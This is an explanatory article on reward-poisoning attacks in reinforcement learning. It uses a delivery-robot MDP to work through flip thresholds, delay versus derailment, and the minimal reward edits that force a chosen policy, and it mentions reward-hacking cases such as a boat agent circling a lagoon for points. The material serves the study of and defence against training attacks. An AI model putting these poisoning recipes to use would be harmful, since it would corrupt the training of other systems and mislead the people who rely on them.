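# Adversarial reward perturbation in reinforcement learning: how much a single corrupted reward can slow learning

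## What the agent learns from and what the attacker may change

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns to prefer actions that led to high rewards. If the rewards are wrong, it may learn the wrong thing. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If the robot treats these readings as true rewards, it will stand in the shower instead of cleaning, even if its readings everywhere else in the house are correct.

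In adversarial reward perturbation, an attacker deliberately changes rewards while the agent trains, unlike the shower fault, which is an accident. The damage depends on how many rewards the attacker may change, and if there is no limit, no learner is safe. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues take any task with rewards between 0 and 1 and build a second task in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r, with the corruption adjusted so that the agent sees exactly the same rewards in both. The agent can't tell the two tasks apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true totals in the two tasks therefore add up to the number of steps, so a high total in one means a low total in the other. If the attacker may change only one reward, the agent may well recover, and the main question is how long that takes.

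### A task with two routes

The standard model of a learning task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each state-action pair. A reward entry is the reward for one such pair.

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a fork. The low road leads straight to the customer and gives a reward of 0.6. The high road gives a reward of 0 and leads to a bridge. At the bridge the robot can cross, which delivers the parcel and gives a reward of 1, or turn back to the fork, which gives a reward of 0. This Markov decision process (MDP) has two states besides the customer's door, the fork and the bridge, and four reward entries, one for each action in those states. An episode is one run from the fork to a delivery, and training consists of many episodes. A policy specifies which action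 to take in each state, such as "high road at the fork, cross at the bridge".

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counted for less: each step of waiting multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the high road returns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the low road returns 0.6. The high road is the best policy, and its gap over the nearest rival is 0.3. A more impatient robot with γ = 0.5 would get only 0.5 from the high road and should take the low one. As Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out, discounting also keeps returns finite in tasks that never end, while in tasks of known length one can simply set γ to 1. (The gap here would then be 0.4.)

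### Learning from readings

At the start the robot knows none of these numbers. Q-learning, the standard method for small tasks, keeps a table with one Q-value for each state-action pair: the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. After each step it corrects one number in the table. If the agent took action a in state s, read the reward r and arrived in state s′, the correction is

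Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the step size η says how far to move towards the new evidence.

Suppose every Q-value starts at 0, the step size η is 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The first time the robot crosses the bridge, it receives a reward of 1, and its Q-value for crossing rises to 0.5. The next time it takes the high road from the fork, it receives a reward of 0 and arrives at the bridge, where the best Q-value is now 0.5. The update target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the Q-value for the high road moves halfway there, to 0.225. If an attacker changes the reward for that step from 0 to −0.4, the target falls to 0.05 and the Q-value reaches only 0.025. This is 0.2 lower than it would have been without the attack, which equals the step size times the change in reward.

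False estimates also spread, because the maximum in the update carries values backwards from each state to the states before it. Murphy traces this in a row of three cells with a reward of 1 at the end, a step size of 1 and γ = 0.9. The first episode gives the last cell its value of 1, the second gives the middle cell 0.9, and the third gives the first cell 0.81. A false reward at the end of the row would spread back in the same way.

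If the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, Q-learning provably converges to the correct Q-values for the rewards the agent observes. If one state-action pair gives the same false reward at every visit, Q-learning therefore converges to the Q-values that would be correct if that reward were real.

Visiting every pair means sometimes taking actions that look bad. The simplest way to do this is epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent takes the action that looks best, except on a small fraction of steps, epsilon, when it picks at random. With two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, the agent picks the worse-looking action 5% of the time, however far apart the two estimates are. So if a false reading has made the high road look worse, the robot still takes it on an average of one in twenty visits to the fork, and has a chance to correct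 the mistake each time. Optimistic exploration adds a bonus to each action's estimate that shrinks as the agent gains experience of that action, so little-tried actions look attractive. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018) built this bonus into Q-learning. Regret is the total true reward the agent loses during training by not following the best policy from the start. Each episode on the low road adds 0.3 to the regret.

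### Three attackers

The attacker sits between the task and the agent and changes only the reward that the agent reads. When the robot crosses the bridge or the customer gets the parcel, the true reward is still 1, even if the agent reads a different number. Performance must therefore be measured by true reward, as it is in Everitt and colleagues' definition of regret. They cite an agent in a boat-racing game that received high observed reward by circling in a small lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

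Three kinds of interference matter when only one reward can be changed at a time. A fixed attacker picks one reward entry and one change before training and keeps both throughout. A per-episode attacker may alter one entry in each episode, choosing it based on what the agent has done. A one-off corruption is a single false reading. Δ is the largest change allowed to any one reading.

| | Fixed attacker | Per-episode attacker | One-off corruption |
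|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | The MDP and the learning method | The same, plus the agent's history and current Q-values | As for the per-episode attacker; nothing, if it is an accident |
| When the choice falls | Once, before training | At the start of each episode | Once, at any step |
| Size of the change | Up to Δ, the same throughout | Up to Δ, set anew each episode | Up to Δ |
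| Entry visited twice in one episode | Both readings false | Both readings false, by the same amount | One reading false |

The last row matters because a fixed attacker's changes add up. Suppose the robot takes the high road, turns back at the bridge, takes the high road again and then crosses. A fixed attacker who subtracts 0.4 from the high-road entry does so twice in that episode, while a one-off corruption happens only once. Over a thousand episodes with one visit each, the fixed attacker's changes total 400, against 0.4 for the one-off corruption. Theorists usually state their bounds on regret in terms of this total, called the corruption level, C.

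The table assumes that the attacker knows a great deal. This is the usual worst-case assumption. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), for example, the attacker knows everything except how future random draws will fall. An attacker who knew less could do no more damage. The per-episode attacker is weaker than many in the literature in one respect, because it must choose an entry at the start of the episode. If the agent never visits that entry, every reading in the episode is true. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sees each state, action and reward before deciding what to report, and may do this at every step. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers an attacker who corrupts a set fraction of time steps, and calls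 the attacker adaptive if it uses the agent's past interactions. By that definition, the per-episode attacker is adaptive and the fixed attacker isn't.

Δ may have to be large, since a false reading can be far from the true reward. Everitt and colleagues note that this happens in all their examples, where the reading is high but the true reward is small or zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a reading outside that range would reveal the attacker, the natural upper limit for Δ is 1, the whole range.

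### Delay, derailment and forced policies

An attack causes delay if the agent still learns the best policy, only later, and derailment if the agent never learns it. Suppose a fixed attacker raises the reading on the low road from 0.6 to 0.8. The high road is still worth 0.9, so a robot that keeps exploring and shrinks its step sizes properly will end up on it, though perhaps later than it would without the attack. If the attacker raises the reading to 1 instead, the low road will always look better, and learning the readings more accurately will strengthen the robot's preference for the wrong road.

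The same split appears in the training of language models. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests for computer code, which sometimes rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. In their mathematical model, the outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Wrong answers die out if J is above zero, with the checker's errors mainly changing the speed, but they take over if J is below zero. Training runs on Python programming tasks with artificial noise showed the same turning point at zero. Late in training, the share of wrong answers in the model falls in proportion to 1/(J × time), as long as the rate of rejecting correct answers is above zero and stays the same. For example, if the checker accepts 90% of correct answers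 and 10% of wrong ones, J is 0.8. If it accepts 50% of wrong ones instead, J is 0.4, and the model needs about twice as long to reach the same low share of wrong answers. The noise in this study is random and affects every reward, so the threshold itself doesn't apply to an attacker who can change only one entry.

*Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021) comes closer to the single-reward case. Its agents learned to reach goals in a 20 × 20 grid using SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Only goals gave a reward and reaching one ended the episode, so the attacker could falsify at most one reward per episode. The attacker knew nothing about the learner and flipped the sign of the goal reward with a set probability, starting at episode 1,000, when the agents already had a working policy. At a probability of 0.3, performance collapsed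 within a few episodes, then partly recovered for epsilon-greedy agents with little exploration. Above 0.4, the agents did not recover.

The average reward the agent observes explains much of this. If the attacker flips a reward's sign with probability p, that average is (1 − 2p) times the true reward, which is 40% of it at p = 0.3, zero at 0.5, and opposite in sign above 0.5. The partial recovery at 0.3 is harder to classify. The goals still gave positive rewards on average, and in the right order, so learning may only have been delayed, and the experiment may have ended before the agents could recover. But the agents also used a constant step size, so the weight on new rewards never shrank, and runs of flipped rewards could have kept disrupting what they learned however long they trained. A finite experiment can't distinguish a long delay from derailment without some argument about what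 would happen with more training.

Most published work on reward poisoning studies a third outcome: forcing the agent to adopt a policy of the attacker's choice. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task attackable if the attacker can hold a competent learner to the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, with a corruption level that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The attacker does this by leaving the readings on the target policy alone and falsifying those on its rivals. To force the low road, the attacker would subtract 0.4 from the high-road entry. The high road then appears to be worth 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the low road, so the robot seldom takes it and the attacker seldom has to falsify a reading. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also show that on some tasks no attack of this kind can succeed with so little corruption, even when the learner has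 no special defences.

That result is less reassuring about delay than it seems. With only two routes, keeping the robot off the best one means forcing it onto the other, but with ten, an attacker may be unable to force the robot onto any particular route and still be able to keep it off the best one for a long time, or forever.

### When has the agent learned?

Learning time is the number of episodes until the agent meets a stated standard. The slowdown is learning time under attack divided by learning time without it, and it is infinite if the attacked agent never meets the standard. Two standards are common. The agent meets the policy standard once its greedy policy (always taking the action with the highest Q-value) becomes optimal and stays optimal. It meets the regret standard once its average regret per episode falls below a chosen tolerance and stays there.

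The policy and regret standards can disagree badly. Suppose that, without an attack, the robot takes the low road for its first 100 episodes, then always takes the high road and stops exploring. Its learning time by the policy standard is 100 episodes. Its regret stops growing at 100 × 0.3 = 30, so its average regret per episode falls to a tolerance of 0.03 after 1,000 episodes. If a per-episode attacker tricks it into taking the low road for one episode in every later hundred, its regret after 1,100 episodes is 30 + 10 × 0.3 = 33, and the average is again 0.03. The slowdown is 1.1 by the regret standard but infinite by the policy standard, because the greedy policy never stays optimal.

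Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) proved more generally, in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, that an agent with small regret may still make the worst possible choice infinitely often. They also showed that neither a bound on regret nor a cap on the number of episodes with a loss above some fixed size guarantees that the agent converges to the best policy. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the weaker claim that an agent can have small regret without finding a particularly useful solution.

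The regret standard can also be too lenient or too harsh. If the low road's reward were 0.88, the gap would be 0.02, and a robot that never left the low road would satisfy a tolerance of 0.03 from its first episode. But an epsilon-greedy robot with a fixed epsilon of 0.1 keeps taking the low road on 5% of its visits to the fork even after it has learned everything. In the original task, its expected regret is therefore at least 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 per episode. With a tolerance of 0.01, its learning time is infinite even without an attacker, so the slowdown is undefined.

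## Working out what one permanently altered reward does to the best policy

A fixed attacker in effect gives the agent a slightly different task. If the original best policy is still best in that task, the attack can only cause delay, at least for an agent that keeps exploring, but if another policy is now best, the attack causes derailment. Anyone who knows the rewards and transition probabilities can determine which will happen before training starts, by working out how often each policy would collect the altered reward.

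### Visits and the flip threshold

A policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, score policies in this form: for each state, they multiply the share of discounted time that the policy spends there by the reward it collects there, and add up the results. Dividing the score by 1 − γ gives the ordinary return. Each weight then becomes N, the expected number of discounted visits to the entry, where a visit after t steps counts as γ^t. If an attacker adds δ to one entry, only one term of the sum changes:

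change in a policy's return = δ × N

N depends on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on the rewards, so the attack doesn't change it. The delivery robot's best policy takes the high road immediately (N = 1) and crosses the bridge one step later (N = 0.9). Cutting the crossing reward by 0.1 therefore lowers the policy's return by 0.09, from 0.9 to 0.81.

Now compare the best policy with a rival. If the gap between them is g, and they visit the altered entry N* and N′ times, the gap after the attack is g + δ × (N* − N′). The rival overtakes when this falls below zero. To bring that about, the attacker must either cut an entry that the best policy visits more often or raise one that the rival visits more often. The smallest change that does it, the flip threshold, is

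flip threshold = the minimum, over such rivals, of g / |N* − N′|

If every policy visits an entry equally often, changing it has no effect on their ranking.

The minimum runs over many rivals, since a task with ten states and four actions in each has more than a million policies. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), the earlier conference version of the same work, proved that if every policy keeps returning to every state, a policy is best when it beats its neighbours, meaning the policies that differ from it in a single state. The ten-state task has only 30 neighbours to check.

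The robot has only two alternatives to the high road. It can take the low road or circle forever between the fork and the bridge. With γ = 0.9, the thresholds are as follows.

| Change | Rival that overtakes | Gap | Difference in visits | Flip threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the high-road reward | Low road | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Raise the low-road reward | Low road | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Cut the crossing reward | Low road | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
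| Raise the high-road reward | Circling | 0.9 | 4.26 | 0.21 |
| Raise the turning-back reward | Circling | 0.9 | 4.74 | 0.19 |

The other three possible changes never displace the best policy. Raising the crossing reward helps the robot because it widens the gap. These thresholds apply to a fixed attacker. An attacker who can switch entries between episodes may need a change only half as large.

### Why a loop multiplies the effect

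The most dangerous entry in the table is the reward for turning back at the bridge, even though its true value is zero and no sensible route includes that move. Turning back returns the robot to the fork, so it can take the high road again and collect the false reward repeatedly. Its discounted visits to the entry add up to 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …, which is 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or 4.74. Under the true rewards, circling is worth 0.9 less than the best policy, three times the low road's shortfall, but raising the entry by just over 0.19 makes circling the best policy. The robot then never delivers anything and loses 0.9, compared with 0.3 on the low road. The boat that circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets was stuck in the same kind of loop.

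The effect grows as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, the circling robot makes about 50 discounted visits, and the threshold falls to 0.02. With no discounting, any raise is enough if the episodes are sufficiently long. Even a bonus for the right action can make the best policy worse at the task. A robot that gets an extra 0.22 each time it takes the high road does better by repeatedly returning to the fork than by delivering.

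So it isn't safe to check only the second-best policy. The low road is second best here, but as the alteration grows, a policy with a much lower value becomes the best first because it visits the altered entry so often.

### How long the delay lasts below the threshold

Below the threshold, an attack can slow learning by shrinking the gap that the agent observes. Suppose the best policy earns 0.2 more per episode than the only alternative, and the attacker lowers a reward that only the best policy collects, once per episode and with no discount. The difference in visits is 1, so the flip threshold is 0.2, and lowering the reward by c leaves an apparent gap of 0.2 − c.

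The number of episodes needed to detect a smaller gap depends on how noisy the rewards are. If returns vary from episode to episode with a standard deviation of σ, the average of n episodes has a typical error of σ/√n. If the agent can tell two policies apart once this error falls to half the gap, it needs n = 4σ²/gap² episodes of each policy. With σ = 1, that means 100 episodes of each when there is no attack. The table applies the same rule to larger and larger cuts, as a worked example rather than a published theorem.

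| Cut | Apparent gap | Episodes of each policy | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 400 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 0.18 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | 40,000 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 0 | No number is enough | Infinite |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 100, to learn the wrong policy | Infinite |

Most of the increase in delay occurs just before the cut reaches the threshold. Raising the cut from 0.18 to 0.19 quadruples the delay, so an assessor who knows the gap only to within 0.01 can't predict the slowdown from a cut of that size. Beyond the threshold, the agent learns the wrong policy, slowly when the cut is just past the threshold and faster as the cut grows. At a cut of 0.4, it learns the wrong policy as fast as it would have learned the right one, so the speed of learning would look normal.

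The attack also causes more regret than an equally hard task with no corrupted reward. If the true gap were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the agent would need 100 times as many episodes, but each episode spent on the rival would lose a tenth as much reward, so regret would be about 10 times as large. When the attack makes a true gap of 0.2 look like 0.02, the agent needs just as many episodes, but each one spent on the rival still loses 0.2, so regret is about 100 times as large.

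A general result supports the gap-squared rule, but only as an upper limit. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that if a task's best policy beats every other policy by at least ε, the expected number of steps on which the agent departs from that policy is at most a constant times (regret + another constant) / ε, where regret is measured by the rewards that the agent observes. Many learning methods have regret that provably grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, T. For these methods, the share of wrong steps falls at least as fast as 1/(ε√T), so the time needed to push it below a given level grows at most as 1/ε². A learner may do better. In a task with no randomness, one observation reveals a reward exactly, and any delay comes from how slowly the agent's old estimates recover.

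### One reward that installed a chosen policy

An attacker may want to choose the policy an agent learns, not only slow its learning. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) showed how to compute the smallest change to the recorded rewards that makes an agent adopt a target policy. In one of the paper's tasks, that change altered a single reward. The attacker edits the rewards in a fixed set of recorded steps before the agent learns from them. The agent then estimates the transition probabilities by counting and each reward entry by averaging, and computes the best policy for the estimated task.

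Write r⁰ for the true recorded rewards, r for the edited ones and π† for the target policy. The attacker's problem is to minimise the size of r − r⁰, subject to three conditions:

- R(s, a) is the average of the edited rewards recorded for action a in state s.
- Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the expected value of Q(s′, π†(s′)) in the next state s′).
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every state s and every action a other than the target action.

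The second condition computes Q-values assuming that the agent follows the target policy from the next step on. The third makes that assumption true by requiring the target action to have the highest Q-value in every state, by a margin of at least ε. All the conditions are linear, so the problem is convex and standard software can find the attack that changes the rewards least. A solution always exists if rewards can take any value, because the attacker can choose any table of Q-values and work backwards to rewards that produce it.

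How many rewards the attacker changes depends on how the size of the attack is measured. Minimising the sum of squared changes favours many small changes, while minimising the sum of absolute changes tends to leave most rewards alone. Ma and colleagues tried both on a grid where an agent walks from a start cell to a goal. The reward is −1 for entering a white cell, −10 for entering a grey cell and 2 for reaching the goal. The best policy takes a long route, and the target policy takes a shortcut through grey cells. With the sum of absolute changes, the smallest attack raised one reward by 3.27 and left the rest unchanged. The true rewards had a total size of 105.

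The altered reward was the one for the action "go up" in the goal cell. After reaching the goal, the agent stays there forever and keeps choosing among four actions, all of which originally earned 0. The attacker had to raise the reward for "go up" slightly in any case, because the target policy prescribed that action and all four were tied. But raising it by 3.27 meant that the agent could collect a reward at every step after reaching the goal. Arriving sooner then earned enough extra reward to outweigh the shortcut's two penalties of 10.

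Both routes end in the goal cell, so their discounted visits to it differ only over the steps the shortcut saves. If the shortcut takes K steps and the long way takes L, the difference is γ^K + … + γ^(L−1). With made-up lengths of 5 and 11 steps and γ = 0.9, this comes to 2.77, so raising the reward by 3.27 could overcome a gap of about 9.

This attack works only if the agent keeps collecting rewards after reaching its goal. If the episode ended there, as it does for the delivery robot, the altered entry would not exist. The agent must also accept a reading of 3.27, though no true reward in the grid is above 2. In a second grid, with two goals, the attack with the smallest total change altered 12 of 124 entries by a total of 1.05. This suggests that the first grid was unusually convenient for the attacker, although changing a single entry might also have worked in the second, since the program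 minimises the total change and not the number of entries.

A still smaller task shows that the size of a reward change is a poor guide to its effect. The task has two states, A and B, and in each the agent earns 1 for staying and 0 for moving to the other. With γ = 0.9, staying forever returns 10. To make the agent always move, Ma and colleagues' attack (which here minimised the sum of squared changes, with a margin of 1) swapped the two rewards, changing all four entries by 1. They compared this with reward shaping, which aims to speed up learning by adding reward when the agent reaches promising states and subtracting it when the agent leaves them. Shaping also changed all four entries by 1, but the best policy stayed the same and the calculation of Q-values converged in a single round.

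An attacker who could alter only one entry and only wanted to push the agent off its best policy would need far less. An agent that starts in A and stays there makes 10 discounted visits to that entry. Moving to B and staying there returns 9, which is 1 less than staying in A. Dividing that gap by the 10 visits gives a flip threshold of 1/10, so a cut of just over 0.1 sends the agent to B.

### What it costs to force a policy

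Ma and colleagues also bounded how much an attacker must change the rewards, using the target policy's worst shortfall, the largest amount by which the Q-value of its action trails that of the best alternative in any state. At least one reward must change by (1 − γ)/2 times this shortfall (plus the margin) or more, and no reward needs to change by more than (1 + γ)/2 times it. For the robot with the low road as the target and a negligible margin, these limits are 0.015 and 0.285. An attacker who can alter every entry can succeed with changes of about 0.103, raising the low-road reward and cutting the high-road and crossing rewards by that amount. An attacker who can alter only one entry must change it by at least 0.3, which exceeds the upper limit, so only the lower limit applies to single-entry attacks.

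These costs concern the size of each change. If the agent learns as it goes, the corruption level C matters as well. A successful attack makes the agent follow the target policy almost all the time, so if the attack depends on a false reward along that policy's own path, the attacker has to supply it in almost every episode. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore have the attacker leave the target policy's own rewards alone and cut the others. For an action a in state s that the target policy doesn't use, the required cut is

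(neighbour's lead over the target policy + ε) / (how often the neighbour visits s)

or nothing, if this is negative. The neighbour here is the policy that takes action a in state s and otherwise copies the target. The formula is the flip threshold again, with a safety margin added, for an entry that the target policy never visits. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the cheapest attack of this kind makes all these cuts at once.

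In simulations on a chain of four states, the average amount by which the attacker changed rewards per step fell towards zero when it left the target policy's rewards alone, and stayed high when it altered them. But allowing changes to those rewards could make the largest single change much smaller. An attacker who wants to keep the total change low would therefore leave the target policy's rewards alone, while one who wants each reward to look plausible might alter them too.

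An attacker who can alter one entry can follow this recipe only if one cut is enough, as it is with two roads. If there are ten roads and the target is the fifth best, the attacker must cut the entries for the four better roads. The attacker could instead raise the reward on the target road until it beats the other nine. That takes only one entry, but the total, C, then grows with every episode. This doesn't stop the fixed attacker, because the limit Δ applies to each reading and not to the total.

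The position of the altered reward also matters. Raising a reward late in the target policy's path can make every choice that leads there look better, as it did in Ma and colleagues' grid. But it can't change a choice the agent makes afterwards, unless that choice leads back to the altered reward. A single altered reward, however large, therefore can't produce a target policy that makes suboptimal choices in several unconnected places.

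### Rewards with a ceiling and a floor

Rakhsha and colleagues allow rewards of any size, so the attacker can always lower them enough for the attack to work. In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied the case where every observed reward must lie between 0 and 1. They kept the rule that the attacker leaves the target policy's rewards unchanged, and found a task in which no such attack works, even if the attacker knows the whole task.

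The task has two states and lasts two steps. In state 1, staying earns 0.25 and moving to state 2 earns 1. In state 2, staying earns 0.6 and moving to state 1 earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to follow a target policy of always staying in its current state. From state 1, this policy earns 0.25 twice, for a total of 0.5. The agent could instead move to state 2 and stay there. The attacker can lower the reward for that move to 0 but no further, and can't change the 0.6 for staying in state 2, because staying is the target policy's action there. Moving and then staying therefore earns at least 0.6, which is more than the target policy earns.

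The result depends on the rule about the target policy's rewards. Without it, the attacker could make the target policy the best one by cutting the rewards for both moves to 0 and raising the reward for staying in state 1 to just over 0.3. Rangi and colleagues justify the rule with the same concern about the total amount of manipulation. They also show that an attacker who can change the agent's actions as well as its rewards can force any policy, with a total amount of manipulation that grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes.

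The same small task shows that this kind of resistance helps little against an attacker who only wants to stop the agent from learning the best policy. Starting in state 1, the best policy moves twice and earns 2. The second-best policy moves once, then stays in state 2, and earns 1.6. Only the best policy collects the reward for moving out of state 2, so cutting that reward by more than 0.4, from 1 to below 0.6, makes the second-best policy look better. A cut of this size is well within the permitted range.

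Changing any one of the other three rewards can't make another policy strictly better. Raising either reward for staying to its ceiling of 1 produces only a tie, and the reward for moving out of state 1 would have to fall by 1.5, which would put it below the floor, for another policy to do better. The ceiling and floor therefore protect the agent at three of the four entries, but the attacker can still change the best policy by altering the fourth.

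### A test for which tasks resist

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turned the question of whether an attacker can force a given policy at low total cost into a single calculation. They work with linear MDPs, in which each state-action pair has a list of d features and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. An ordinary table of entries is the special case with one feature per entry. For a given target policy, a convex program looks for the false rewards that give the largest margin ε under three constraints:

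- In every state that the target policy visits, the Q-value of its action is at least ε above that of any other action.
- The rewards for the target policy's own actions in those states keep their true values.
- The parameters that define the false rewards stay within a fixed size (a norm of at most √d at each step of the episode).

The task is attackable if the largest possible margin, ε*, is above zero. Otherwise, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call it intrinsically robust. In Rangi and colleagues' example, ε* is −0.1 because the target policy earns 0.5 and the attacker can't reduce what the rival policy earns below 0.6.

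For one half of the proof, suppose ε* is positive. The attacker uses the false rewards that the program found, which make the target policy look best by at least ε*. An agent whose regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes can only rarely depart from that policy, so the attacker seldom has to falsify a reward.

The other half is a proof by contradiction that uses LSVI-UCB, a standard optimistic learner. Suppose ε* is negative but a small amount of corruption still makes this learner follow the target policy in nearly every episode. The learner then receives a vast number of rewards for the target policy's actions, and the corruption is too small to shift their averages by much, so its estimates for those actions approach the true values. It also keeps ranking those actions above all others. Its estimates therefore correspond to a set of rewards that satisfies all three constraints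 with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts the assumption that ε* is negative. A separate argument covers the case where ε* is exactly zero.

To test the prediction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used three simulated control problems (a two-legged running robot, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum) and a small grid game. Most realistic problems aren't linear MDPs, so they trained neural networks to produce linear approximations of all four. For each problem, they collected 100 approximations that the program classed as attackable and 100 it classed as robust, then attacked a learner in each approximation for up to 20,000 episodes. The learner ended up with the behaviour the attacker wanted, such as running backwards, in 97% to 100% of the attackable cases, and avoided it in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

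They also checked whether the attacker's changes to the rewards tapered off, by extending a straight line from early training and seeing whether the total change stayed below it. The results matched the prediction in at least 92% of cases, but the check is weak because changes that settled at a lower constant rate would also pass.

These results suggest that the program predicts well, but they don't show that any of the four problems is safe. The same problem produced both attackable and robust approximations, depending on how the network's training happened to go, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that the guarantee may not hold for the original problem. Small errors in the rewards can also change the verdict when ε* is close to zero. In randomly generated tasks, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the reward parameters left at least 98% of the clear verdicts unchanged,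 but only 60% of those where ε* was within 0.1 of zero.

If the attacker can alter only one entry, a "robust" result still holds for the same target policy and a small total perturbation, because this attacker has fewer options. An "attackable" result may not hold, since the program's solution may depend on altering many rewards. For an ordinary reward table, one can fix every reward except one at its true value, solve the program again, and repeat this for each entry that the target policy doesn't use. This is harder when state-action pairs share features, because changing one parameter shifts the rewards of many pairs at once.

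A "robust" verdict doesn't cover attacks that raise a reward on the target policy's own path, because the total change to the rewards then grows in proportion to the number of episodes. For example, raising the low road's reading from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.4 in almost every episode. Each verdict also applies to only one target policy. Rangi and colleagues' task is robust if the attacker wants the agent always to stay, but a single cut of just over 0.4 is enough to make it move once and then stay. An attacker who only wants to keep the agent from the best policy can pick whichever rival takes the smallest change to promote, and the flip threshold is the size of that change.

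## How long a learner takes to correct a wrong estimate

A one-off corruption leaves every later reward reading true, unlike an attack that keeps altering the rewards. The best policy therefore does not change, and an agent that keeps trying every action will eventually learn it, so the attack can only delay learning. The delay depends on how often the agent collects true readings and how quickly they outweigh the false one.

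A single false reading that is off by δ shifts the average of n readings by δ/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. False readings that keep recurring can cause a lasting error. The blog post *Why Vanilla Q-Learning Breaks Under Corrupted Rewards* covers rewards that each have a small, fixed chance of being false. Q-learning then converges to the Q-values for the average reading, which can be wrong by as much as the largest shift in any average reward divided by 1 − γ. Rare false readings can still cause large errors if they are far enough off. Suppose two actions earn 1 and −1 and lead to equally good states, and one reading in a hundred is false. False readings of −100 for the first action and 100 for the second bring the averages to −0.01 and 0.01, which permanently reverses their order.

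### Constant step sizes and averages

Take two training runs with the same random draws, identical except that one reading in the second run is off by δ. Suppose first that the action ends the episode, so that its Q-value depends only on its own reward. With a constant step size η (also called the learning rate), the false reading puts the two estimates ηδ apart. Each later update keeps a share 1 − η of the old estimate and adds the same true reading in both runs. After n more updates, the difference is

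ηδ × (1 − η)^n

With η = 0.1, a reading that is off by 10 moves the estimate by 1, and 22 true readings then shrink that error to below 0.1.

An agent can instead average all its readings, which amounts to a step size of 1/n at the n-th visit. The error after n readings is then δ/n, no matter which reading was false. If the first reading was false, the error falls to a tenth of its original size by the tenth reading but takes until the hundredth to fall to a hundredth, whereas a constant step size of 0.1 reduces it that far in 44 readings. The average is less affected by late corruption. A false reading at the thousandth visit shifts it by only δ/1000, compared with δ/10 for a step size of 0.1.

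### When an action leads back to its own state

Errors last much longer if the action returns the agent to the same state. In Ma and colleagues' two-state task, staying in state A earns 1 each time, so with γ = 0.9 the true Q-value of staying is 10. Of that, 1 comes from the immediate reward and 9 from the agent's own estimate of what staying will earn later, so if the estimate is wrong, the target it moves towards is wrong too.

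Suppose the two runs disagree by e about the value of staying, and staying has the highest Q-value in both. The next update keeps (1 − η)e of the old disagreement and brings back ηγe through the target. The new disagreement is

(1 − η(1 − γ)) × e

Each true reading now removes a fraction η(1 − γ) of the error instead of η. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that is 1% per update instead of 10%, and reducing the error tenfold takes 230 updates.

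If the step size is 1/t at the t-th update, the error after T updates is proportional to the product of the factors 1 − (1 − γ)/t. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) works out this product. It is roughly exp(−(1 − γ)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)), and since the sum inside grows like ln T, the error shrinks only as

T^−(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 this is T^−0.1, which falls to a tenth only when T is about 10^10. If the first reading is off by 1, the error is 0.95 after the second reading, 0.52 after a thousand and 0.26 after a million.

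The table gives the number of true readings needed to cut the error tenfold when the first reading is false. The numbers are worked examples, calculated by multiplying out the factors.

| Step size at the n-th update | Action ends the episode | Action leads back, γ = 0.9 | Action leads back, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 230 | 2,302 |
| 1/n | 9 | About 1.5 × 10^10 | About 10^100 |
| 1/√n | 3 | About 160 | About 13,500 |
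| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) | 1 or 2 | 99 | 909 |

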